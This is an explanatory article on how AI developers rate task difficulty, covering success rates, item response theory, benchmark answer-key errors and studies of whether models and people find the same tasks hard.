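# Measuring task difficulty by a model's own success rate, and what this hides

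## What makes a task hard, and hard for whom?

In AI training and testing, task difficulty is a rating that orders tasks from easy to hard. Developers use these ratings to choose which tasks a model should practise on, to build tests that are neither too easy nor too hard, and to report results. The rating can come from people, for instance from an examiner's judgement or students' marks. A developer can also let the model try a task several times, count the right answers, and call the task easy if the count is high. Developers often prefer this method because it costs little and needs no human opinion about the task.

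The two kinds of rating can disagree badly. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students, with 30 problems in its 2026 edition. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 97% on it, according to Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Benchmarks*, which describes MathArena, their platform for testing models on mathematics. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave the same model five realistic pictures and asked it to count separate regions, such as patches of grassland seen from the air. The model got two right, while three people who took the same test got all five. Five pictures is a tiny sample, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 shows the same split. It got none of the five region counts right but scored 100% on AIME 2026, according to MathArena results relayed by Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

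A child can count up to ten objects in an ordinary photograph by touching or pointing at each one in turn. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on this task in *Give the Model a Finger*. When the models had to answer immediately with a number, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 92.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 74.4% and Grok 4.5 58.9%. The study did not include the flagship models of late 2026, so the gap may be smaller now.

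### Items, attempts and success rates

An *item* is a single question or task with an answer that a person or a program can mark right or wrong. An *attempt* is one answer by a model to an item; the literature on training calls it a rollout. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt at the same item can come out differently from the first. The *success rate* (or pass rate) is the share of a model's attempts at an item that are correct. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, write it as an average over K attempts:

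$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = y^*]$$

Here $a_k$ is the final answer in attempt $k$, $y^*$ is the correct answer, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise.

This is an estimate, and often a rough one, because attempts cost money and developers make few of them. *MathArena* (2025), an earlier paper on the platform, gives pass rates out of 4 attempts per problem. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's description of its new model, averages over 8. Lugoloobi and colleagues made 50 attempts per item with small models but only 5 with a larger one, because of the expense. The usual formula for the standard error is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/K}$, where $s$ is the true success rate and $K$ is the number of attempts. If a model's true success rate on an item is 50%, the estimate is typically off by 25 percentage points with 4 attempts, 18 with 8, and 7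 with 50. A model that solves an item one time in ten will fail all of 8 attempts 43% of the time, which makes the item look impossible.

Even with many attempts, a success rate depends on the model's settings as well as the model. On Zhang and colleagues' full 85-item test, which covers 17 kinds of item, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% by reasoning alone, while agents that could write and run their own image-analysis code solved between 24.7% and 50.6%. The success rate also depends on the marking rules. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* counts an answer as wrong if it runs into the length limit, and Jia and colleagues count an unreadable answer as wrong. MathArena's first marking program instead sent badly formatted answers back to the model for a second try at the format. A low success rate can therefore result from badly formatted answers as well as from a hard problem.

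"Pass@8", which is easy to confuse with the success rate, usually means that at least one of eight attempts was correct. A model with a 25% success rate on an item will get at least one of eight attempts right about 90% of the time, so the same item can look hard in a report that uses the success rate and easy in one that uses pass@8.

### Three families of difficulty

*Human difficulty* is difficulty as people define it, and there are several ways to measure it. The quickest is to ask an expert. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) includes among its human measures an expert rating of easy, medium or hard for each question in ARC, a set of school science questions. Each rating takes a little paid time, and an expert can misjudge what other people struggle with.

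School grade takes even less work to obtain when the items come from school tests, because the organisers have already sorted them. The Kangaroo contest, a mathematics competition for schoolchildren around the world, groups its problems by grade. *KidVis* (2026), a set of ten kinds of visual task, uses age similarly, targeting abilities that children have usually developed in full by six or seven. Grade is a coarse measure, though, because it puts two or three dozen problems on one level without ranking them.

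Human success rates are much finer, but they require many people. Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), in *M3Kang*, had results for each of 114 Kangaroo problems from more than 68,000 students because the Catalan mathematical society had already run the contest. Researchers without existing data have to recruit people, and usually recruit few; Zhang and colleagues had three. Another measure is the time a competent person needs. It suits long jobs such as writing a program, where most professionals would eventually succeed and a success rate would separate the items poorly. It is also the most expensive measure to collect, since somebody has to do the whole job while being timed.

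All of these measures show how hard an item is for people, and the result depends on which people are tested. A problem that half of AIME contestants miss is much harder than one that half of all ten-year-olds miss. Researchers sometimes use the length of the question or the number of steps in its solution instead, but these are properties of the text, and a long question can be easy.

*Model-relative difficulty* is how hard a task is for the particular model that a developer is training or testing, judged by that model's results. It is usually measured by the success rate, where a low rate means a hard item. The other common measure is the *loss*, the penalty that training is designed to reduce. For a language model, the loss is generally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct text, so it is about 0.7 if that probability is one half and 4.6 if it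 is one in a hundred. Computing the loss takes a single pass over a reference answer, and the model doesn't have to attempt the task. But the loss depends on how probable that particular wording was, so it can be high even if the model would reach the right result another way.

Measuring success rates takes computing time. Ten thousand items with eight attempts each make 80,000 answers, some of them very long, and the developer has to repeat the process when the model changes. The ratings can go out of date quickly. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reports that on ClockBench, a test of reading the time from pictures of clock faces, the best model read 13.3% of the faces correctly in September 2025 and 66.7% a year later, while the human figure stayed at about 90%. Model-relative difficulty measures what a particular model can do at present, with particular settings,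 and for many purposes that is what the developer wants to know.

*Pooled model difficulty* is calculated from the answers of many models. The simplest version is the share of models that get an item wrong. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, refines this by estimating the models' ability and the items' difficulty together. Kordi and colleagues used published results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six tests, because running that many models themselves would have cost far too much. Pooled difficulty therefore costs almost nothing for an old public test, but it is expensive for a new or private item that has no existing results. Pooling evens out the quirks of any single model, but it doesn't take into account how hard people find the item. If thousands of models miscount, counting will be rated as hard even if people find it easy.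 Pooled difficulty also describes only the models in the pool, so it may be a poor guide to how a newer, stronger model will perform.

### Four items in two orders

In an invented example, an expert rates four items from 1 (easiest) to 10 (hardest), and a model attempts each one eight times.

| Item | Expert rating | Correct attempts out of 8 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the nine apples in a photograph | 1 | 5 | 63% |
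| Read the time from a clock face without numerals | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| Solve two linear equations in two unknowns | 4 | 8 | 100% |
| Solve a competition problem in number theory | 9 | 7 | 88% |

From easiest to hardest, the expert's order is apples, clock, equations, competition problem. The model's order is equations, competition problem, apples, clock.

Four items make six pairs, and the two orders agree on only two of them: the apples are easier than the clock, and the equations are easier than the competition problem. Those are the pairs that compare like with like. Every pair that sets a picture against a piece of algebra comes out reversed. (The step from 8 correct to 7 is well within chance, so another run might swap the equations and the competition problem. It would be much less likely to move the clock above either of them.)

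Now suppose the developer reports results separately for the easy half and the hard half. With the expert's ratings, the model gets 7 of 16 attempts right on the easy items (44%) and 15 of 16 on the hard ones (94%), which would prompt any reader to ask why. With the model's own ratings, the same 32 attempts give 94% on the easy items and 44% on the hard ones, which looks normal. Any model's results would look normal this way, because "easy" now means that the model got the item right. The model's own ratings therefore can't show that it fails at easy things, even though that might be a true and useful warning.

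### Why developers use the model's own success rate

There are good reasons to measure difficulty by a model's own success rate, and they come mostly from training. *Training* repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to what the developer wants. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model attempts items, an automatic checker marks its answers, and the model is adjusted to make answers like the correct ones more probable.

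In RLVR, the success rate is almost a by-product, because the model has already made the attempts and the checker has marked them. No expert has to rate the items, which matters when there are many thousands, and every item gets a number, including new program-written items that no student has seen. Human difficulty scores are scarce at that scale. Lugoloobi and colleagues relied on a set of about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty scores from students' results, and they valued it because it let them compare human and model difficulty on the same questions.

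The success rate also shows where the model can still improve. The model learns little from practising on items it always solves, and if it never solves an item, the checker has no correct attempt to reward. In the example, a developer who relied on the expert's ratings might drop the apples and the clock as too childish and spend the training budget on number theory that the model has nearly mastered. A developer who used the model's own results would spend the budget on the pictures, where training could help. Kordi and colleagues even argue that human-centred measures of difficulty are not well suited to studying language models.

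That position seems reasonable for choosing the next practice item, but it is weaker once the rating is used outside the training run, in a test or a report. People who decide whether to rely on a model have their own sense of difficulty, and they tend to assume that whoever can do a hard task can do an easy one. This is usually true of a person, since someone who solves olympiad problems can count apples, but it may be false of a model. Difficulty ratings from people are one way to find out where it is false. This raises the question of what developers and the people who oversee their models lose when the model's order of difficulty replaces the human one.

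## How does item response theory measure difficulty, and what does the result depend on?

A success rate depends on both the item's difficulty and the ability of whoever attempts it. Item response theory (IRT) separates the two by placing every test-taker's ability and every item's difficulty on one scale. The resulting difficulty is a fixed property of the item only under a condition that may not hold when people and language models are analyzed together.

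### From reading tests to a formula

In 1951, the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how 125 former pupils with serious reading difficulties had progressed. Each pupil had read harder texts as the years went by, so the error counts weren't comparable. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch recalled in *On Specific Objectivity* (1977) that he had about 500 schoolchildren read two or three of the texts each, and found that a child's errors in one text were roughly proportional to their errors in another. One number for each child and one for each text were then enough to predict the errors, apart from chance.

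For items with only right and wrong answers, Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, gave a formula that statisticians now call the Rasch model or the one-parameter model. In today's notation it is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty. Only the difference between them matters. A test-taker with $\theta = 1$ has a 73% chance on an item with $b = 0$, a 50% chance on one with $b = 1$ and a 12% chance on one with $b = 3$. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of solving it. The unit of the scale is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds, and one more logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

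Rasch's formula assumes that all items separate strong from weak test-takers equally sharply and that nobody scores by guessing. American testing researchers, notably Frederic Lord and Allan Birnbaum, developed versions without these assumptions in the 1950s and 1960s. The three-parameter model is

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The *discrimination* $a$ sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. With no guessing, a test-taker one logit above an item's difficulty has a 62% chance of success if $a = 0.5$ and an 88% chance if $a = 2$. The *guessing* parameter $c$ is the chance that a test-taker with very little ability still gets the item right, so it is often near 0.25 for a question with four options. If $a = 1$, raising $c$ from 0 to 0.25 raises the chance of success for a test-taker two logits below the item's difficulty from 12% to 34%.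 Setting $c$ to 0 gives the two-parameter model, and also setting $a$ to 1 gives the Rasch model.

When items differ in discrimination, which of two items is harder can depend on the test-taker's ability. For example, if item A has $b = 0$ and $a = 0.5$, and item B has $b = 0.5$ and $a = 2$, a weak test-taker with $\theta = -1$ has a 38% chance of answering A correctly and a 5% chance on B. A strong test-taker with $\theta = 2$ has a 73% chance on A and 95% on B. The order of difficulty reverses even though both items follow the formula exactly.

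### How researchers fit the parameters

The data form a table with a row for each test-taker, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. Software searches for the abilities and item parameters that make this table most probable. One common method adjusts the abilities while holding the item parameters fixed, then adjusts the item parameters while holding the abilities fixed, and repeats until the estimates barely change. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) use this method in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. Another method averages over a distribution of possible abilities, so the software can estimate the item parameters without first fixing an ability for each test-taker.

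Because only the difference $\theta - b$ enters the formula, the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Researchers usually set the zero point at the average ability of their test-takers, so an item with $b = 2$ has a difficulty two logits above the average ability of that group.

Some items get no usable difficulty. If every test-taker fails an item, a higher $b$ always fits the data better, so the estimate rises towards infinity unless the researcher imposes a limit. If every test-taker succeeds, the estimate falls towards negative infinity in the same way. An item with an estimated discrimination of zero also has no usable difficulty, because a model's estimated ability does not help predict whether it will get the item right, and no point on the scale marks where success becomes likely. Takayama and Shimizu estimated a discrimination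 of zero for 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics items in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge.

### Rasch's claim and its condition

Rasch wanted difficulty to work like a physical measurement. A comparison of two items, he wrote, should be "independent of which particular individuals were instrumental for the comparison". His formula has this property, and the algebra is short. The odds that a test-taker solves item $i$ are $e^{\theta-b_i}$. Among test-takers of ability $\theta$ who solve exactly one of the items $i$ and $j$, the share who solve $i$ is

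$$\frac{e^{\theta-b_i}}{e^{\theta-b_i}+e^{\theta-b_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,b_i-b_j}}$$

The ability $\theta$ has cancelled out. If item $j$ is one logit harder than item $i$, then 73% of those who solve exactly one of them will have solved $i$, in a weak class and a strong class alike. A tester can work out the gap between the items without knowing how able anyone is. (With unequal discriminations the cancellation fails, because a different number multiplies $\theta$ in each term.)

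The algebra depends on $b_i$ and $b_j$ being the same for everybody. In *On Specific Objectivity*, Rasch stressed that the independence holds only within a specified "frame of reference", which includes a defined collection of test-takers and items. He also grouped the children in his reading data by their total number of errors and found that the texts kept the same relative difficulty in each group. This is good evidence that weak and strong readers among Danish schoolchildren found the same texts hard, but it isn't evidence about any other kind of reader.

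### When two groups need two difficulties

Suppose that people and models have the same average ability on a test as a whole, and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every one of them has $\theta = 0$. On one item, 80% of the people and 20% of the models succeed. Solving Rasch's formula for $b$ gives $-\ln(0.8/0.2) = -1.39$ for the people and $+1.39$ for the models. If a researcher puts both groups into one table, the estimate depends on the mixture:

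| Test-takers in the table | Share correct | Estimated $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 80% | −1.39 |
| People and models in equal numbers | 50% | 0.00 |
| 100 people and 4,900 models | 21% | +1.31 |
| Models only | 20% | +1.39 |

With equal numbers of models and people, the item's estimated difficulty is exactly average, which is wrong for both groups. The estimate in the third row is almost the same as the one for models alone, even though it includes data from a hundred people.

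Specialists in educational testing call this *differential item functioning* (DIF). *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), which deals with school tests, says DIF occurs when the chance of a correct answer depends on the examinee's background even after accounting for ability. A group that does worse on every item has lower ability as the test measures it, so its lower scores alone don't indicate DIF. DIF can reflect a real difference in a narrower skill that the test is meant to cover, rather than a fault in the item. That seems the likelier explanation when people can count apples in a photograph and models of equal overall ability can't. Deleting the item would hide that difference.

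*Measurement invariance* is the corresponding requirement for a whole test. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a definition from Meredith (1993):

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ stands for the answers, $\xi$ for the ability or trait the test should measure, $g$ for the test-taker's group, and $F$ for the distribution of the answers. In other words, once we know someone's ability, knowing their group shouldn't help us predict their answers. The idea developed separately from IRT. Thissen, in *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis*, traces it to factor analysis in the 1930s and says it eventually came to mean the same thing as the absence of DIF.

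Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't interpret a model's score on a human test as a human trait until they have tested for invariance. They add that invariance can also fail between models, because developers fine-tune them on different data. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a model with extra legal training can score higher overall than one that is much better at chemistry. A single ability number for each model doesn't show this difference, and the estimated difficulty of the law questions will depend on how many such models are in the pool.

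Testing for DIF between people and models is difficult because the zero point of each group's scale is arbitrary, so the group's answers show only the gaps in difficulty between items. If people find apple-counting easier than linear equations and models find it harder, we can't tell from the answers whether apple-counting is unusually hard for models or the equations are unusually easy. Analysts therefore line up the two scales using *anchor items*, which they assume are equally hard for both groups. Many items might meet that assumption for pupils from two regions. It is much less clear which items a twelve-year-old and a language model find equally hard, and choosing different anchors would change which items show DIF. The test also needs hundreds or thousands of examinees in each group for each item, according to *Finding Words Associated with DIF*.

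### The same questions in eleven languages

Measured difficulty changes even when all the test-takers are models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compared translated versions of two tests. They gave 102 models the 250 school mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 questions from Global MMLU in 7 languages. They then fitted the Rasch, two-parameter and three-parameter formulas separately for each language for MGSM, and for each subject area within each language for Global MMLU.

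To look for DIF, they anchored the comparison on the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. This removed the overall effect of a language being harder for the models. They then tested each remaining item for a shift relative to English. On average across languages, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items had shifted significantly (range 34% to 63%), compared with 31.8% for Global MMLU (range 21% to 69%). The mean shift was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. For a flagged item, the chance of a correct answer typically changed by about 38 percentage points. Swahili had the highest share of shifted items on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

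These percentages leave out the anchors, which were the most stable items by design. If none of the anchors shifted, the shares of all items would be closer to 36% and 24%. Some of the shifts probably come from poor translations, which a test developer could fix. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and much larger models may handle Swahili and Telugu better. Still, a large minority of the difficulties didn't carry over between supposedly equivalent questions answered by the same models. Difficulties are unlikely to carry over more reliably from models to people.

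Difficulty was still the most stable of the three parameters. On MGSM, agreement between languages on the ranking of items was 0.54 for difficulty under the Rasch formula and 0.19 for discrimination under the two-parameter formula, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. The ranking of the models was more stable across languages than the ranking of the items. When Dhar and colleagues used the Rasch formula to select half the items in one language, scores on that half ranked models in another language much as the full test did, with a median rank correlation of 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. This makes sense because items that become harder and items that become easier partly cancel in a total score. A developer who labels individual tasks as easy or hard relies on the difficulty of each item, where no such cancelling occurs.

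### Models as test-takers

When IRT was first applied to language technology, the answers came from people. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, calibrated test items on answers from a human crowd and then placed a computer system on the resulting scale. They pointed out that ability estimates are relative to the population whose answers were used for calibration. Three years later, the same researchers published a method that replaced the human crowd with artificial test-takers, and much of the current work on language models uses only model answers. When models stand in for students, the estimated difficulties tend to be shifted and closer together, according to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026).

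Models are also scarce. A national exam has many thousands of candidates, but a benchmark with thousands of items may have results from only a few dozen models. Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking one model the same question many times makes that model's row of the table less noisy but doesn't add another test-taker. In their simulations, the error in the item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, so ten times as many models cut it only to about a third. Under Rasch's formula, the standard error of $b$ is at best $2/\sqrt{N}$ logits for $N$ test-takers, which is 0.06 logits with 1,000 test-takers, 0.2 with 100 and 0.58 with 12.

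*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a neural network to estimate four parameters for each of 41,871 items in 11 benchmarks from the answers of 12 models. The parameters stayed fairly similar when the network was refitted on random subsets of the items, but this doesn't show that twelve other models would have produced the same difficulties. It is easier to accept the paper's broader finding that item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities above 3.0. Under Rasch's formula, a gap of two logits means an 88% chance of success, so even the hardest items were mostly easy for those models. The strongest of them belonged to the generation of DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and the gap is probably wider now.

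Takayama and Shimizu try to get more information out of each model by using the probability it gives to the correct option on a multiple-choice question, which some evaluation systems record. A probability such as 0.6 is more informative than a 1 or a 0. In their simulations, adding 50 models with such probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong marks improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong marks. But many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before answering has no single probability to record. Mixing the two kinds of data also creates a problem. Twenty-two models had results on two public leaderboards, and their estimated abilities tended to be higher on the one with right-or-wrong marks. Much of the difference seems to come from the scoring. A model that gives the correct option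 a probability of 0.6 gets 0.6 on the leaderboard that uses probabilities and full marks on the other.

Large public collections of results contain fewer independent test-takers than they appear to. Sühr and colleagues note that one leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built on a handful of pre-trained ones. Takayama and Shimizu likewise warn that the 6,544 models in their MMLU data were not all developed independently. When they plotted estimated ability against average probability of a correct answer, most models derived from Mistral's open models fell on a separate curve from the others. Related models tend to share errors. If 114 models made errors with an average correlation of just 0.1 after accounting for ability, they would provide about as much information on an item's difficulty as nine independent models. A weakness in one popular base model could then raise the estimated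 difficulty of a whole class of items.

The population of models also changes every few months. If a researcher refits the scale with newer, stronger models and again sets the average ability to zero, every difficulty falls, although no item has changed. Old items can serve as anchors to correct for this, but only if models have improved evenly across items, and often they haven't. For example, the past year's jump in the best score on the clock-reading test ClockBench amounts to about 2.6 logits. Difficulties estimated for clock items in 2025 would now be far too high relative to those of items on which models had improved less, and no single correction to the whole scale would fix that.

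### Items that are hard because the answer key is wrong

Sometimes an item looks hard because its official answer is wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched for such items in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items, using the answers of 114 models from 2023 to 2026. Some of the benchmarks contain multiple-choice questions in mathematics and science. In the others, the model picks the best of two or more responses to a request.

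Land and Bikel used a four-parameter formula, which adds a ceiling $d$ to the chance of success:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (d-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Stronger models should match the official answer more often on a hard item whose answer key is correct, but less often on an item whose key is wrong, because they tend to find the true answer. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling $d$ set to 1 and once with it set to 0, and flagged the item if the second version fitted better. A two- or three-parameter formula has no adjustable ceiling, so it has to fit the same pattern by changing difficulty or discrimination, and an item with a wrong key can look like a very hard question.

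Land and Bikel flagged 874 items, about 5% of those to which they could fit the model. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding debatable ones, 95% were mislabelled. Checking some 20,000 items by hand was impractical, so these verdicts come from GPT-5.4, based on arguments generated by several strong models. This makes the evidence somewhat circular, because the method also flags items where strong models disagree with the answer key. Land and Bikel reviewed the top of the list themselves and found that GPT-5.4 had correctly identified many faulty items but sometimes marked the official answer as correct when "debatable" would have been fairer.

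Land and Bikel flagged faults in 32% of the hard chat items in RM-Bench, but in under 1% of the items from two well-known mathematics collections. Many errors came from mechanical rules for building the benchmark, and others had passed unchanged from an older dataset into newer ones. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the response marked as better states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' responses, matched the faulty answer keys 78% of the time on benchmarks of that kind, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have trained on overlapping data, in which case the items were easy for it because its training data had in effect included the key.

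Flagging is also more accurate with more models. With all 114 models, 98% of the top 100 flagged items were mislabelled, again excluding the debatable ones. The figure was 90% with 29 models and 71% with 7.

The method can't distinguish a wrong key from a mistake that strong models share. If weak models guess and strong models choose the same attractive wrong answer, success falls with ability, just as it does when the key is wrong. Land and Bikel excluded 1,685 items from the fitting because the generative models all got them right or all got them wrong. Most were items that every model got right, but Land and Bikel treated unanimous failure as a separate sign of a wrong key. That is reasonable for most benchmarks, but it would also flag a sound item that people find easy and every model gets wrong. This is why they treat their flags as a list for review and not as corrections. Someone still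 has to work out the correct answer to each flagged item, which takes a few seconds for the photograph of nine apples.

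## Do models and people find the same tasks hard?

The largest comparison so far found little agreement. Kordi and colleagues used Rasch's formula to rank the items on six public tests by how hard they were for a pool of thousands of models. They then compared these rankings with measures that researchers commonly use for human difficulty. These were school grades or expert ratings for some tests, the length of questions and answers for every test, and the number of solution steps for mathematics.

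To compare two orders they used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks. In the invented example with the apples, the clock, the equations and the competition problem, every item is two places off, so the correlation is 1 − 96/60 = −0.6. Real values are easier to picture as pairs of items. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.4 means that the two orders agree on about 64% of pairs, where tossing a coin would give 50%. A correlation of 0.13 means 54%, and 0.88 means 85%.

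Most of the correlations lay between −0.3 and 0.3. These are the strongest positive ones and some of those below zero:

| Test | Measure | Correlation with pooled model difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Steps in the solution | 0.49 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Steps in the solution | −0.08 |
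| MuSR (long stories, such as murder mysteries) | Answer length | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option exam questions) | Answer length | −0.28 |

The top figure needs some caution, because the paper's appendix omits it from a list of moderate correlations and describes the correlations with answer length as consistently negative. On ARC, the school science test with expert ratings, all the correlations were positive but weak.

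Length and number of steps are only proxies for human difficulty. School grade is closer, but it mainly reflects when schools teach a topic. One third-grade item in ARC is about a rolling ball pushed in the direction it is already moving. Three large models, including Llama 3 70B, failed to answer that it speeds up, and the item ranks among the hardest tenth for models. This looks like a real difference between models and people. An eighth-grade item about the harm a dam can do ranks among the easiest tenth for models, but most adults would probably find it easy too. A high-school item on the minimum sample size for an election poll is very hard for models, but many high-school students might well get it wrong too, because the formula gives 1,536.6 and the options include both 1,536 and 1,537.

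The choice of items also weakens some of the correlations. Kordi and colleagues used only the top one of MATH's five difficulty levels, so that human label is the same for every item. BBH's makers chose its tasks because language models did poorly on them. The measure of difficulty for models seems sound, since two Qwen3 models from outside the pool did steadily worse from the easiest tenth of items to the hardest. The weak correlations are therefore good evidence that grade and length are poor guides to which items are hard for models. Finding out whether people struggle with the same items would require counting how many people get them right.

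### Exams with students' results

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used exam items whose difficulty had been measured from people's answers. For example, more than 300 medical students had answered each medical item. The researchers gave the items to 21 models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, and used Rasch's formula to estimate how hard each item was for the models as a group.

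| Exam | Items | Rank correlation with student difficulty | Items that about 90% or more of the models solved | The same share among the third hardest for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

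The low medical figure is partly a ceiling effect. When every model answers every item, an item's Rasch difficulty depends only on how many models got it right. For three quarters of the medical items, that number is 19, 20 or 21 out of 21. The models' results can barely rank those items, whatever order the students' results put them in, and stronger models would make this worse.

The disagreement was also almost entirely about items that students found hard and models found easy. Among the third of items that students found easiest, the share that most models failed was at most 1.3% in each of the four exams. Predictions of these models' results based on student difficulty would therefore often be too low and almost never too high. This is reassuring only for written exam questions, which are plentiful in training data and rarely produce the apple-counting kind of failure, where people find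 a task easy and models don't.

Li and colleagues also showed each model the items with their correct answers and asked it to predict how hard students would find them. The average correlation with student difficulty was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, ahead of the newer GPT-5 at 0.34. The models' predictions tended to resemble one another more than they resembled the students' results, especially among the stronger models. Models therefore seem to share a partly wrong idea of what a hard question looks like, though this finding concerns their predictions and not their own mistakes on the items.

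According to the paper, the models' own results match student difficulty even less well than these predictions do. That is true compared with the best predictors, but the average correlations for the predictions (0.13, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.41, in the order of the table) are almost the same as those for the models' results. Asking a model to answer as a weak student would help little, because this typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Averaging a model's difficulty predictions across several student roles worked better, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise averaging out.

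### Word puzzles, scrambled code and videos

Three studies outside ordinary exams report moderate agreement, at least for some models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) has the most human data. It uses the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players get seven letters and must list words of at least four letters that use only those letters and always include a particular one. Tuck and Verma had success rates from 10,000 solvers for each of 58 puzzles, and they tested 39 combinations of model and reasoning setting, drawn from Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human difficulty and a model's tendency to miss a word was 0.28 to 0.30 for the four standard Qwen3 models, 0.36 for a fifth with a different architecture, and just over 0.4 for the two commercial models.

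Part of this agreement comes from word length, since people and models both do worse on long words. Length affects models much more, though. People succeeded about 1.3 times as often on four-letter words as on words of seven or more letters, while for models the ratio ranged from 1.5 to over 71.

Models often missed some short, common words that most people found. On average, 91% of people found "data" and 94% of the configurations missed it. The results for "papa" and "annotation" were similar. Thirty of the 39 configurations were Qwen3 models, which missed most words of any kind. But even if all 30 had missed "data" every time, the other nine must have missed it about 73% of the time to produce the 94% average. Tuck and Verma hypothesize that models rely too much on how plausible a sequence of letters looks. The puzzle also requires solvers to come up with the words themselves, so a model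 that leaves out "data" might well accept it as a word if asked. The human success rates may also be somewhat inflated, because people could use official hints.

Results for programming are more mixed. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, reused an experiment in which 50 computer science students read short functions and predicted their output. Each of the 20 functions had five versions: the original, one with meaningless variable names, one with misleading names, one with a scrambled order of execution, and one that combined renaming with scrambling. Student accuracy fell from 40% on the originals to 31% on the combined version. Le and colleagues gave the same 100 items to seven small models and compared their success rates with the students'.

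The four models trained specifically for step-by-step reasoning had correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 with the students. The other three, two of which specialised in code, had correlations of 0.02 to 0.10, which chance could easily explain. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation even though only 3% to 6% of its answers were right, or about one success in 25 attempts at each item. CodeLlama succeeded two or three times as often as Phi-4 Mini but showed no agreement with the students, which suggests that the near-zero correlations don't come from having too few successes to rank the items.

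Much of Phi-4 Mini's failure also depended on the prompt. On the original functions, its accuracy was 0% with a bare request and 65% with a worked example and an instruction to go step by step, so its success rate reflects trouble with the prompt as well as with the code. The human data are also limited. If each student saw each function only once, every item had about ten human answers. Seven models of at most 8 billion parameters are too few to show that reasoning training causes the difference between the two groups of models.

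The third study tests a video model rather than a language model. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, used Physion, a set of 1,200 short videos in which objects roll, fall or collide and the viewer has to predict whether two of them will touch. They compared the answers of about 100 people per clip with those of V-JEPA2, a model that learned from unlabelled video. They left V-JEPA2 unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output, eight times from different random starting points. V-JEPA2 was right on 73.2% of clips and people on 74.2%, yet the correlation between clip difficulty for the model and for people was only 0.38.

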